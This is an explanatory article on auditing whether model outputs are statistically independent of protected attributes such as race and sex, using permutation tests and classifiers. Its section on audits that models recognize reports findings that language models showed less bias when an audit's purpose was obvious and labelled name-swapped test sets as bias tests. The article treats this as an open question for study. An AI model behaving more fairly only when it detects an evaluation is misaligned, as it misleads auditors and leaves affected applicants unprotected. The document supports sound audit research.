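# Testing whether a deployed model's outputs are independent of protected attributes: fairness audits with classifiers

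## What independence from a protected attribute means

A fairness audit examines whether an automated system gives different results to people who differ in a protected attribute (A), such as sex, race or age. An attribute is protected if the law or the auditor forbids unequal treatment based on it. Outside auditors rarely see how the system works, but they can often get a list of people with each person's protected attribute and output (O), which is whatever the model returned for that person, such as a decision, score, ranking position or text. With this list, an auditor can test whether O and A are statistically independent. One way is to train a classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into classes, on the pairs of outputs and attributes.

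For example, the hiring vendor pymetrics had job applicants play online games, and its models scored their play from 0 to 1, recommending applicants who scored above 0.5. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the scores for 4.2 million applications to 156 employers, along with the race of the roughly 40% of applicants who had reported it. Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The gaps were much wider in some individual positions.

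An outsider who has only the scores and attributes can establish that the models recommended applicants from some groups more often than others, and with millions of applications, chance is not a plausible explanation. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of how good the applicants were or how well the models picked suitable people. They could not tell whether a less discriminatory procedure would have served the employers as well, and they did not see whom the employers hired. A gap of this kind also does not prove that an employer broke the law.

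### Decisions, scores and texts

A model's output O is independent of a protected attribute A when every group has the same chance of every output. In symbols, P(O in S | A = a) = P(O in S) for every group a and every set S of possible outputs. Equivalently, the joint distribution of O and A is identical to their product distribution, and this form matters more for testing. The joint distribution describes real pairs, in which each output is matched with the same person's attribute. The product distribution describes pairs made by drawing an output and an attribute separately. Under independence, a person's output doesn't help predict their group.

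A yes/no decision is independent of a protected attribute exactly when all groups have the same positive rate, because a group's share of "yes" decisions also determines its share of "no" decisions. The fairness literature calls this demographic parity or statistical parity. In the pymetrics recommendations, the positive rates for white and Black applicants differ by 5.8 percentage points.

When a model outputs a score, independence has to hold at every threshold. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, write the condition as P(O ≥ z | A = a) = P(O ≥ z | A = b) for every threshold z, where O is the score and A is the protected attribute. They give the example of two groups whose scores both follow a bell curve around 50 but have different spreads. If the standard deviation is 6 in group a and 14 in group b, the groups have the same mean and median, and half of each passes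 at a cut-off of 50. At a cut-off of 60, about 5% of group a passes and 24% of group b. At 40 the advantage reverses, and 95% of group a passes against 76% of group b. Because the means are equal, score and group have zero correlation, but they are still dependent. *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models* (2022) distinguishes a "strong" parity of whole distributions from a "weak" parity of averages.

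New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), its rules call for selection rates, median scores, scoring rates and the ratios between groups. A scoring rate is the share of a group that scores above the overall median. Neither this measure nor the comparison of means in an earlier draft of the rules would detect the difference between the two bell curves in the example. Filippi and colleagues also found the problem in data from a recruitment company that scored 77,460 candidates from 0 to 100 and passed those above 50. Under one of its ten models, candidates of two or more ethnicities scored above the median at 85% of the best-placed group's rate, but above the company's actual cut-off at only 75% of it.

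Text outputs have no natural list of thresholds to check. Independence requires that every group receive each kind of answer at the same rate, which covers length, refusals, tone, advice, and every combination of these. An auditor who compares average length and refusal rate has tested two of the practically endless consequences of independence.

The attribute can also have several parts. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) imagine a population split evenly among Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and a classifier that accepts only Black men and white women. It accepts half of each gender and half of each race, but no Black women. Its output is therefore independent of race and of gender separately, but not of the two combined.

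Independence depends on both the system and the people who pass through it during a given period, so a result can go out of date. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of the public employment agency Barcelona Activa, found that the gender gap in shortlisting shrank from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022.

### The vocabulary of testing

Even when a model's outputs are independent of a protected attribute, two groups in a sample will almost always have slightly different outputs. A hypothesis test is a rule for deciding whether the difference is larger than chance would be likely to produce. The claim that the data may refute, called the null hypothesis, is that the output O and the protected attribute A are independent.

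Suppose a model gives eight applicants, four men and four women, different scores, and every man outscores every woman. With the scores fixed, there are 70 ways to assign the label "man" to four of them and "woman" to the rest. If score and sex are independent, all 70 are equally likely, and only one puts the men in the top four places, so a result this favorable to men has probability 1/70, or about 0.014. This is the p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true, not the probability that the model is fair. Larger samples have too many arrangements to list, so auditors draw a few thousand at random.

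When independence holds, an auditor who rejects it whenever the p-value is 0.05 or less will do so wrongly at most 5% of the time (the false alarm rate, or type I error rate). The test's power is the probability of rejecting independence when it fails, which the auditor cannot fix in advance. Power grows with the sample size and the strength of the dependence, and it also depends on what the auditor compares. A test that compares mean scores has almost no power against the two bell curves above, at least with groups of equal size, even with a sample of millions. A high p-value may therefore mean that independence holds or that the test compared the wrong feature of the scores.

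The calculation with 70 arrangements requires the people in the sample to be exchangeable, which means that the sample has the same joint distribution in whatever order they come. This holds for separate people drawn independently from one population, but not for repeated applications by one person. More than half a million pymetrics applicants applied more than once, and the company reused their game records for 330 days, so one person's applications share an attribute and tend to have similar scores. An auditor who shuffles race across applications as if each came from a different person can get p-values that are far too small.

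The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any one event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Between the recommendations for white and for Black applicants, it is 0.058, the gap in their rates. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) uses this distance to define approximate parity. Two groups satisfy parity "up to bias ε" if the distance between their output distributions is at most ε.

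In the classifier test, an auditor mixes real pairs, each containing an output and the attribute of the person it belongs to, with shuffled pairs, in which each output is matched with another person's attribute. The auditor then trains a classifier to tell the two kinds apart. If outputs and attribute are independent, real and shuffled pairs have the same distribution, so no classifier can do better than chance on new data, though it may do very well on its training data by memorizing it. If a classifier does better on new data than luck would explain, the outputs depend on the attribute.

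Even when a gap in outputs affects thousands of people, a classifier may do only slightly better than chance at telling real pairs from shuffled ones. With equal numbers of real and shuffled pairs, the best possible classifier is right with probability one half plus half the total variation distance between the joint and the product distribution. In a sample of equally many white and Black applicants with the pymetrics recommendation rates, that distance is 0.029, so the best possible classifier would be right only about 51.5% of the time.

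*Asymptotic Distribution-Free Independence Test for High Dimension Data* (2021) turns the idea into a formal test. A classifier rates how real each pair looks in a fresh set of real and shuffled pairs, and the test ranks the pairs by those ratings. Cai, Lei and Roeder developed the test for genetic measurements on single cells, and nothing in it is specific to fairness. "Distribution-free" means that the false alarm rate does not depend on how the two quantities are distributed, so an auditor need not assume that scores follow a bell curve or that texts follow any model. "Asymptotic" means that the false alarm rate approaches its nominal value as the sample grows, whereas the test with eight applicants keeps its false alarm rate within the set limit at any sample size. Being distribution-free does not help the test detect a dependence that the classifier has not learned, or correct for a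 sample full of repeat applicants.

### Equalized odds and similar treatment

Independence ignores what happens to people afterwards, such as whether a borrower repays. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed a criterion that includes this true outcome, Y, in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. A model satisfies their criterion, equalized odds, when O and A are independent given Y. *Flexible Fairness-Aware Learning via Inverse Conditional Permutation* (Lai and Guan, 2024) describes demographic parity as requiring unconditional independence and equalized odds as requiring only conditional independence.

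Independence and equalized odds conflict when outcome rates differ between groups, unless decisions are unrelated to outcomes within each group. Suppose 60% of group a and 40% of group b would repay a loan, and a lender approves 80% of future repayers and 20% of future defaulters in both groups. Equalized odds holds, but the lender approves 56% of group a and 44% of group b, so independence fails.

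Dwork and colleagues define fairness for individuals instead of groups, requiring that any two people who are similar for the task at hand get similar chances of each output. Formally, D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y), where M(x) is the distribution of outputs for person x, D is a distance between distributions and d is a distance between people. The condition depends heavily on d, which a list of outputs and attributes does not contain, and they concede that obtaining it is among the hardest parts of their proposal.

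Treating similar people alike does not guarantee independence, because the groups may differ in what d measures. A model can also satisfy independence while treating similar people differently. Dwork and colleagues describe a firm that interviews minority candidates at the same rate as others but deliberately picks unqualified ones to justify turning the group away later. This is unfair to the qualified minority candidates whom the firm passed over.

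### Whether independence is the right goal

Critics of demographic parity object mainly that it rules out accurate decisions. If defaults are more common in one group, even a lender who foresaw every default would violate it. *Fair Models in Credit* (2023) reports that Räz calls the criterion "non-conservative" because it forces a change in the status quo. *Shapley meets Rawls* (2026) bases the objection on merit, since groups with different qualifications can end up with the same expected result. Using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, Hardt and colleagues estimated that a lender who set thresholds to satisfy demographic parity would earn 69.8% of the maximum profit, compared with 80.2% under equalized odds and 99.3% with one threshold for everybody. But under the single threshold, Black people who would not have defaulted found it much harder to qualify than others did, and demographic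 parity reversed this disadvantage.

Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, describes a difficulty for auditors. A gap between groups may come entirely from a feature that the task justifies using, such as education. Equal rates may also hide unequal treatment, when a model favors a group on one feature and penalizes it on another and the two effects cancel.

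Independence is still worth testing because auditors can compare rates by group without knowing the true outcome. Equalized odds requires that outcome, and nobody learns how a rejected applicant would have done in the job. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) gives this as an understandable reason for New York's choice to measure rates by group, but calls that measure misleading if used alone. Differences in these rates can also matter legally before anyone has assessed merit. In the United States, as Bommasani and colleagues note, evidence of adverse impact can be enough to open an investigation, without any showing of how qualified the applicants were.

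One moral argument about independence concerns where the differences between groups come from. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, distinguish a person's innate potential, the abilities the person has developed, and the measurements an employer sees. Unequal schooling can turn equal potential into unequal ability, and a CV can then understate one group's ability more than another's. Hertweck and colleagues use two counterexamples to reject the general rule that independence is required exactly when the measured differences stem from injustice or bad measurement.

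Most of these objections are aimed at enforcing independence and are weaker against testing for it. A lender who thinks equal approval rates would be a mistake still has reason to find out whether approvals depend on race, and to explain why if they do. The test can't provide that explanation. Hardt and colleagues show this with two imaginary credit scores. One adds the applicant's protected attribute directly to a measure of financial behavior, which looks like profiling. The other is the applicant's wealth, which differs between the groups and alone determines the chance of repayment. They choose the numbers so that score, attribute and repayment have exactly the same joint distribution in both cases. Any test that uses only those three quantities therefore gives the same result for both scores, and an auditor without repayment data has even less information.

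## Choosing the outputs, the attribute data and the unit of analysis

A classifier test uses only a table of outputs and attributes, so the meaning of a rejection of independence depends on how the auditor filled the table. Before training anything, the auditor has to decide which outputs to collect, how to find out each person's protected attribute, and which rows count as separate observations. If the outputs are poorly chosen, the test result is usually correct but doesn't answer the question the auditor meant to ask. Wrong attributes, or related rows counted as separate people, can make the test reject independence when it holds.

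### Logs or constructed queries

An auditor can take outputs from production logs, which record what users asked and what the system returned. Logs contain the requests people make, in the proportions they make them, and any gap between groups in the logs affected real people. But users differ in more than the protected attribute. If men ask a chatbot for code more often than women do, men will get more code. A classifier-based test will then reject independence, even if the model would give anyone the same answer to the same question. The rejection is correct, because outputs and sex are dependent among these users, but it doesn't show that the model responded to anyone's sex. Logs have further problems if the company selected them.

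Constructed queries remove these differences. The auditor writes a set of requests and adds names that suggest different groups, either assigning the names at random or putting every name into every request. The group that a name suggests is then unrelated to the rest of the request, so if the outputs depend on the group, the names must be the reason. The method is older than language models. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2004 study in which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported that fictitious job applications with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctly Black-sounding names.

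Eloundou and colleagues, who studied OpenAI's own models, combined the two approaches. They took the opening messages of real ChatGPT conversations and generated new answers to each one under different user names. They could not replay whole conversations, because a different first answer might have changed what the user wrote next. Across random English requests, they detected harmful gender stereotypes in fewer than 0.1% of the pairs of answers. When users asked for a story, the average for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo was above 2%. An auditor who pools all kinds of requests can therefore miss a difference that is clear in one kind.

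An audit that changes only names misses differences in the model's outputs that are caused by anything else. Groups may write in different styles or about different subjects, and a model may respond to that. For example, a chatbot that gives worse answers to people who write in a particular dialect would pass such an audit.

Requests written for an audit may also differ from real ones. To check how much this matters, Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, put the names of politicians, companies and other entities into sentences written by a language model and into real text with other clues to identity removed. They then compared how far each name shifted a model's classifications in the two kinds of text. For Llama 3 70B in English, the correlation between the shifts ranged from 0.88 for fact-checked statements to 0.95 for political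 parties in the news. Generated sentences can therefore replace real ones in some classification tasks, but Elbouanani and colleagues did not test open-ended answers.

### Audits that models recognize

The form of the question can also affect the result. In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) had 14 models judge appeals for money. The models favored minority claimants when they rated appeals one at a time, but penalized some minority groups when they ranked appeals side by side. When the appeals differed only in the claimants' names, the models mostly split the money equally. Bias was several times larger in audits that hid their purpose.

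Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether the same reversal occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. For each field, they paired each of 12 nameless applications with 40 names, five for each combination of sex and one of four racial groups. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, rated each application from 1 to 5, gave it a yes/no decision, and ranked applications in sets of four. Including follow-up experiments, the study used 40,726 requests.

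Vohra and Ravikiran did not find the reversal. They had planned 36 comparisons. For each field and each kind of question, they compared Black, Hispanic and Asian names with white names, and female names with male names. None of the comparisons showed a difference after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

This null result rules out some disparities better than others. In hiring, the models rated applications with Black names 0.047 points higher, about half the advantage Lukk had found, and the data rule out a ranking penalty for Black names larger than about 0.05 positions. In triage, the ranking comparison could reliably detect only differences of at least 0.23 positions. When Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial disparities in the triage rankings, their analysis estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 but could not distinguish one of 0.10 from zero. Their rating comparisons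 concern averages, so they would miss a difference in spread alone.

In a separate session, Vohra and Ravikiran showed the models the earlier requests and asked what each was for. Some requests contained a set of four applications that were identical except for names from different racial groups. The models labeled all of these sets "a test of fairness or demographic bias" when choosing from a list, and described 89% of them that way in their own words. In every set, the models had given all four applications the same rank.

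The models also tied every set in which the names came from one group and only a hobby or a neighborhood differed, and they called these sets bias tests just as often. The ties therefore don't show that the models hid a preference because they had recognized the test. The instructions allowed ties, and a tie is a reasonable answer for identical applications. Whatever the reason for the ties, a classifier can learn nothing from outputs that never vary, so the test cannot reject independence. Such a result is no evidence about how the model ranks applications that differ in quality.

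Vohra and Ravikiran therefore relied on disguised sets, in which the applications differed in quality and each racial group appeared equally often at each quality level and in each position. The models never tied the applications in these sets, and they called only 2% of the sets bias tests when describing them in their own words. When choosing from the list, they called 70% of them bias tests, but they also gave that answer for 74% of similar sets with no difference in race or sex, so the list probably suggested it.

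Being listed first also moved a candidate up by 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic difference. We can't tell from these data which effect is really larger. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) studied models that pick from a fixed list of answers. Swapping two options changed between 0.0% and 72.6% of choices, depending on the model and the topic. If white names always come first in an audit, a preference for the first position makes outputs depend on race even when the model ignores names. If the auditor randomizes the order or runs every request in both orders, position only adds noise, which reduces statistical power but does not cause false alarms.

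An auditor should also check which names went with which applications. In one follow-up experiment with reworded instructions, Vohra and Ravikiran saw average ratings of 3.01 for Black names and 3.43 for white names. Their schedule had caused the gap by pairing Black names with weaker applications. The same applications had averaged 2.96 and 3.39 under the original wording. After they gave every application equal numbers of names from each group, the averages were 3.23 and 3.17. A classifier test on the first version could have correctly rejected independence, and an auditor could then have blamed the model for a design mistake.

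Vohra and Ravikiran conclude that an audit certifies only the interface and wording it tests. In a small example from Eloundou and colleagues, ChatGPT's suggestions varied with the user's name when the request was for "5" projects for "ECE", which could mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. The difference disappeared when the request was for "some" projects. An auditor who wants a broader conclusion needs to test several wordings and formats, and to include a planted disparity to show that the test can find one.

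### Where the attribute comes from

In a constructed audit, the auditor chooses the names, and the attribute in the table is the group each name is meant to suggest. Names also suggest social class, and a model may recognize the group behind some names better than others. A null result for names therefore does not rule out dependence on race when it is conveyed by dialect, a photograph or an explicit statement.

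With logs, the auditor needs the attributes of real people. The most direct way to get them is to ask, but many people don't answer. Only about 40% of pymetrics applicants reported their race. The law may also restrict collection. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) explains that US lenders must collect race and ethnicity for mortgages but generally may not for other loans. Public records sometimes provide the attributes. North Carolina's voter file, for instance, lists voters' self-reported race. Xin and colleagues also point to a proposal, from UK government work, that trusted third parties hold the attributes and run the evaluation without passing them on to the company.

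When none of this is possible, auditors often infer race from names and addresses. The standard method in the United States, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), combines the racial make-up of people with a given surname with data on where each racial group lives. It takes P(r | s, g) to be proportional to P(r | s) × P(g | r), where r is race, s is surname and g is place. Suppose 30% of people with a certain surname are Black and 70% are white, and a neighborhood is home to 6 in every 100,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 100,000 white Americans. The weights are 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 for Black and 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for white, so a resident with that surname is Black with probability 1.8/2.5, or 72%. The formula assumes that surname and place are unrelated among people of the same race, which fails when relatives live near one another.

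A valid test of outputs O against an inferred attribute Â controls the false alarm rate for the hypothesis that O is independent of Â, but the auditor wants to know whether O is independent of the true attribute, A. One hypothesis can be true when the other is false, because a label inferred from names and addresses also carries information about age, wealth and neighborhood.

A hypothetical lender has 1,000 Black and 1,000 white applicants, and half of each group is under 40. Its model approves everyone aged 40 or over and nobody younger, so it approves 50% of each group, and approval is independent of race. A name-based tool labels 80% of the younger Black applicants as Black but only 40% of the older ones, and it labels everyone else white. Of the 600 people labeled Black, 200 are 40 or over, so 33% are approved. Of the 1,400 labeled white, 800 are 40 or over, so 57% are approved. A test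 that uses these labels will reject independence because approval does depend on the label, even though it doesn't depend on race.

The tool's errors cannot cause false alarms if they are unrelated to the outputs among people of the same true group. In that case, P(O in S | Â) is the sum over groups a of P(O in S | A = a) × P(A = a | Â). If outputs are independent of A, the first factor is the same for every group, and the sum is P(O in S). The errors still reduce the test's power, because they mix the groups and shrink any real gap.

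In practice, labels do not reliably meet this condition. *Who Gets Counted?* (Pipal, Wack and Vogel, 2026) compared three language models with traditional tools on 19,998 North Carolina voters whose self-reported race was known. The voters whom Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled Black were on average 7.4 years younger than they would have been if its labels had been unrelated to age within each racial group. The difference was 1.6 years for pyethnicity, a neural network trained on voter files, and half a year for labels based on surname and county or census tract. If a score depended only on age, a large enough audit using any of these tools could reject its independence from race.

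Xin and colleagues found a similar problem with location. They matched 1.85 million North Carolina voters to average car insurance premiums for their ZIP code, age group and sex. Based on self-reported race, the average monthly premium was $2.66 higher for Black voters than for white voters. When race was inferred from names and addresses, the gap was $3.42, although the mixing of groups through wrong labels would by itself have reduced it to $1.71. The method made more errors in ZIP codes where one group predominated, and these errors were correlated with premiums even after the researchers adjusted for local income, poverty and unemployment.

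Accuracy is a poor guide to whether labels suit an audit. Among voters who reported being white, Black, Hispanic or Asian, pyethnicity was right for 78.5%, and surname combined with census tract was right for about 74%. Haiku labeled only half of the voters. It was right for 89.3% of that half, and pyethnicity was right for 90.0% of the same voters. Using surnames alone labeled 82% of Black voters as white. The language models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better, but Pipal and colleagues show that higher accuracy on the labeled people does not solve the problem. Haiku answered "Unknown" disproportionately for older Black voters, so an auditor who dropped the unlabeled voters would exaggerate the age gap between white and Black voters.

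Wrong labels can also hide a real dependence. In the same sample, 73.3% of Black voters and 20.4% of white voters were registered Democrats. When Pipal and colleagues used the tools' labels instead of self-reports, the gap shrank by between 36% and 65%.

An auditor who has to infer the attribute should get self-reports from at least a subsample. Within each self-reported group, the auditor can check whether people with different inferred labels get different outputs. If they do, a rejection of independence in the full sample may be due to errors in the inferred labels. Without this check, the auditor can report only that outputs depend on the inferred label.

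### What counts as one observation

An auditor can query a model thousands of times, but outputs for the same name, template or person tend to be similar. Suppose the auditor picks 25 names that suggest Black applicants and 25 that suggest white ones, and collects 100 scores for each name. The dataset has 5,000 scores but only 50 names. Suppose the scores don't depend on race, but differences between individual names account for 5% of their variance, perhaps because of an unusual spelling or a famous namesake. One group's 25 names will then score somewhat higher on average by chance, and collecting more scores for the same names won't remove that difference.

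Treating the rows as 5,000 people understates the variance of each group's mean by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of scores per name and ρ is the share of variance due to names. With m = 100 and ρ = 0.05 the factor is 5.95, so the 5,000 scores estimate the means only as precisely as about 840 independent scores would. A comparison of the two means at the 5% level would then wrongly reject independence about 42% of the time, or about 16% of the time if ρ were 0.01. Collecting more scores per name raises the false alarm rate, which reaches about 78% with 1,000 per name and ρ = 0.05.

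The test on 5,000 rows correctly determines whether these 25 names get different scores from the other 25, but it cannot show that race is the reason, because any two sets of names would get slightly different scores. To draw a conclusion about race, the auditor has to treat the names as a sample from all the names that might have represented each group.

The remedy is to shuffle labels across names instead of rows:

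1. Keep all 100 outputs of each name together.
2. Shuffle the 50 group labels among the 50 names.
3. Give each name's new label to all 100 of its outputs.
4. Recalculate the test statistic, and repeat a few thousand times to get the p-value.

The table shows the difference for four of the names.

| Name | Real label of its 100 outputs | After shuffling whole names | After shuffling single rows |
|---|---|---|---|
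| Emily | white | all Black | about half white, half Black |
| Greg | white | all white | about half white, half Black |
| Lakisha | Black | all white | about half white, half Black |
| Jamal | Black | all Black | about half white, half Black |

Shuffling single rows spreads each name's peculiarities evenly over both groups, so the shuffled tables show almost no gap and the gap in the real table looks exceptional. Shuffling whole names keeps those peculiarities intact. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* calls this whole-block exchangeability, which means swapping blocks of related observations without reordering the observations inside them.

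In a classifier test, the auditor must also keep all of a name's outputs together, in either the training data or the held-out half. Otherwise the classifier can learn to recognize Emily's answers and label them "white", and so beat chance on her held-out answers without learning anything about race. In a held-out half with 12 white and 13 Black names, the race labels can still be arranged in about 5.2 million ways. With three names per group there are only 20 arrangements, so the p-value can't be lower than 0.05, however many outputs the auditor collects.

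If the names also differ in sex, the auditor can shuffle race separately among male and female names, so that sex stays balanced. With Vohra and Ravikiran's five names per group, a comparison of Black and white names would allow 252 × 252 = 63,504 arrangements. *Multi-level block permutation* extends this restricted shuffling to data with several levels, such as outputs within conversations within users. In logs, people have different numbers of outputs. If one group uses the system more, a test that shuffles whole people may reject independence for that reason alone. The auditor can avoid this by drawing one output per person or by shuffling only among people with equal numbers of outputs.

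Outputs cluster more in some audits than in others. In Vohra and Ravikiran's study, where outputs were scaled to a standard deviation of 1, the effects of individual names had a standard deviation of only 0.004, so clustering by name hardly mattered. Repeating an identical request can add almost no new information. When Mozo Quesada and colleagues reran 1.19 million questions in a different order, only 0.52% of the answers changed.

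The risk of this error is greatest in the largest audits. Elbouanani and colleagues collected about 1.9 billion data points by putting 984 politicians, 228 countries and 1,200 companies into roughly 1,000 sentence templates per task, with 16 models, three languages and four ways of prompting. At that scale, nearly any difference would look significant if every data point counted as a separate observation. They therefore averaged each entity's scores over the relevant templates and settings before testing. Their comparison of female and male politicians, in which women scored higher, uses 984 averages calculated from 784 million data points.

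Averaging is simple and protects against false alarms from clustering, but it hides any difference in how widely the outputs for a name or person vary. Shuffling whole names or people protects equally well and leaves every output available to the classifier.

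## Training a classifier to tell real pairs from shuffled pairs

Once the table has one row per person, with an output O and a protected attribute A, the auditor can begin the test. If the rows are in random order, the procedure of Cai and colleagues is:

1. Cut the list into a training half and a held-out half.
2. Keep the real pairs in each half as they are.
3. Make an equal number of shuffled pairs in each half by moving every attribute one place along. Each output gets the next person's attribute, and the last output gets the first person's (a cyclic shift).
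4. Train a classifier on the training half to tell real pairs from shuffled ones.
5. Use the trained classifier to score every pair in the held-out half, and check whether real pairs tend to score higher than shuffled ones.

With six people, the table looks like this:

| Person | Half | Output | Real attribute | Attribute after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | training | 72 | woman | man |
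| 2 | training | 55 | man | man |
| 3 | training | 81 | man | woman |
| 4 | held-out | 64 | man | woman |
| 5 | held-out | 49 | woman | woman |
| 6 | held-out | 77 | woman | man |

The classifier learns from six examples. Three are real: (72, woman), (55, man) and (81, man). Three are shuffled: (72, man), (55, man) and (81, woman). Person 2's pair stays the same after the shift because the next person is also a man. With two groups of equal size, about half of all pairs stay the same, so even the best classifier will often be wrong.

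The auditor should randomize the order of the rows before shifting the attributes, because companies often supply sorted lists. If all the men come before all the women, shifting the attributes by one row changes almost none of them, and the shuffled pairs are nearly identical to the real ones.

The last step produces the rank-sum statistic R, the share of comparisons in which a real pair scores below a shuffled one. R is about one half under independence and smaller if the classifier has learned a real dependence. The auditor then uses a p-value to judge whether R is smaller than chance would plausibly produce.

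### Why the auditor splits the sample once

Suppose a chatbot's answers are long texts, all different, and independent of the user's sex. An auditor trains a very flexible classifier on real and shuffled pairs from 1,000 people, half of them women. The classifier can memorize which sex went with each text in the real pairs. Shuffling changes the sex paired with the text for about 500 people, and for them the classifier gets both the real and the shuffled pair right. For the others, the two pairs are identical, so it gets one of the two right. Its accuracy on the training data is therefore about 75%, even though the answers are independent of sex. A test on those same people would almost always wrongly reject independence.

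The same classifier is right about 50% of the time on the held-out half, whose texts it has never seen. The general reason, given in *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* (Kuchibhotla, 2020), is that exchangeable cases stay exchangeable after scoring if the scoring rule comes from independent data. A badly trained classifier therefore reduces the audit's power but does not cause false alarms.

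The cyclic shift uses everyone in both the real and the shuffled pairs, so a sample of 2,000 people gives 1,000 pairs of each kind for training and 1,000 of each for testing. To get shuffled pairs that share nobody with the real pairs, the auditor would have to divide each half again and shuffle only one of the two quarters. That would leave 500 pairs of each kind for training and 500 of each for testing.

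The drawback is that real and shuffled pairs are no longer fully independent. Each real pair shares its output with one shuffled pair and its attribute with another, but shares nothing with the other 998. Cai and colleagues show that this limited dependence does little harm. They prove for two types of model that training on shifted pairs still leads to the right classifier as the sample grows, and their p-value formula accounts for the dependence in the held-out half.

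### What the ideal classifier computes

Let p(o, a) be the density of the joint distribution at output o and attribute a, and p(o)p(a) the density of the product distribution. For a yes/no decision, these are simply probabilities. Since there are equally many real and shuffled pairs, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a pair (o, a) is real:

θ(o, a) = p(o, a) / [p(o, a) + p(o)p(a)]

This is the ideal classifier score. Dividing it by 1 − θ(o, a) gives

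θ(o, a) / [1 − θ(o, a)] = p(o, a) / [p(o)p(a)]

The odds that a pair is real thus equal the ratio of the joint density to the product density. If real and shuffled pairs were not equally common, the ratio would equal these odds times a known constant, as *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) points out.

For example, a model outputs yes for 60% of men and 40% of women, and the sample has equal numbers of each. The pair (yes, man) has probability 0.30 in the joint distribution and 0.25 in the product distribution, so its ideal score is 0.30/(0.30 + 0.25), or about 0.55. The pair (yes, woman) has probabilities 0.20 and 0.25, so its ideal score is about 0.44. If the output were independent of the protected attribute, the two distributions would be identical and every pair would have an ideal score of exactly 0.5.

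The same formula applies when o is a text of 2,000 words. The score still measures only how much more often the output occurs with this attribute than it would if the two were independent. The auditor can then compare two lists of numbers, which is much easier than comparing two collections of texts.

This reduction preserves any dependence between the outputs and the protected attributes. A result by Cai and colleagues implies that, with the ideal classifier, R is below one half by at least half the total variation distance between the joint and product distributions, and by at most the full distance. In the example, the distance is 0.10, and R is 0.45 if ties count as half.

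In practice, a classifier only estimates θ. R depends only on how the pairs rank by score, so the estimates can be far too high or too low as long as their order is roughly right.

### Why a model without interactions finds nothing

Logistic regression is often the first classifier an auditor tries. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results, and converts the total into a probability. The simplest version models the log odds that a pair is real as b₀ + b₁O + b₂A, and it cannot detect any dependence between O and A.

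In the six-person example, the real pairs in the training half contain the outputs 72, 55 and 81 and the attributes woman, man and man. The shuffled pairs contain the same outputs and attributes and differ only in which output goes with which attribute, so neither a high output nor the attribute "woman" is a sign that a pair is real. The best-fitting weights b₁ and b₂ are therefore exactly zero, and every pair gets a score of one half.

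The classifier needs interactions, which are rules such as "a high score together with 'man' suggests a real pair". Adding the product O × A to the model lets it detect a difference in average scores, but distinguishing the two bell curves with equal means and different spreads requires a term such as O² × A. An auditor rarely knows in advance which terms to add, and for texts there would be too many to list. Cai and colleagues therefore use neural networks, which can learn interactions from the data, as can ensembles of decision trees.

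### Predicting the attribute directly

If the attribute has only a few categories, the auditor can skip the shuffled pairs, train a classifier to predict A from O, and check whether it beats chance on held-out people. Both designs test for the same dependence, because the density ratio p(o, a) / [p(o)p(a)] equals P(A = a | O = o) / P(A = a), the factor by which seeing the output changes the probability of the attribute.

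*Equitable Intelligence in Practice* (Wang, Clark and Peña, 2026) used classifiers to audit three small open models acting as librarians. The models answered emails signed with names that suggested one of two sexes and one of six racial or ethnic groups. For each model, the researchers collected five runs of 500 answers in an academic setting and another five in a public one. They trained three types of classifier on four runs at a time and tested them on the fifth. No classifier predicted race or ethnicity significantly better than chance. For Llama 3.1 8B in the academic setting, an ensemble of decision trees predicted the sender's sex with 55.8% accuracy and logistic regression with 53.6%.

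The difference came mainly from one word. Llama opened with "Dear" and the name in 66.1% of answers to women and 48.4% of answers to men. Guessing "woman" whenever this greeting appeared and "man" otherwise would have been right about 59% of the time, more often than any of the trained classifiers. The third classifier, a neural network, reached only 51.9%, which was not significant. If Wang and colleagues had used only that classifier, they would have missed the difference.

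Direct prediction is usually better for comparing two groups. The classifier doesn't have to learn interactions, so even a linear model of word counts can work. Its accuracy can also be further above chance. With equally many white and Black applicants and the pymetrics recommendation rates, the best possible classifier would guess race correctly 52.9% of the time, compared with 51.5% for telling real pairs from shuffled ones. For a yes/no decision and two equal groups, the shuffled-pair test needs about twice as many held-out people for the same power, because shuffling adds random variation.

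Shuffled pairs are more useful when the attribute, such as age, does not fall into a few categories. To predict age as a category, the auditor has to divide it into bands, which hides differences within each band and makes the result depend on the cut-offs. A classifier that tells real pairs from shuffled pairs can take age as a number.

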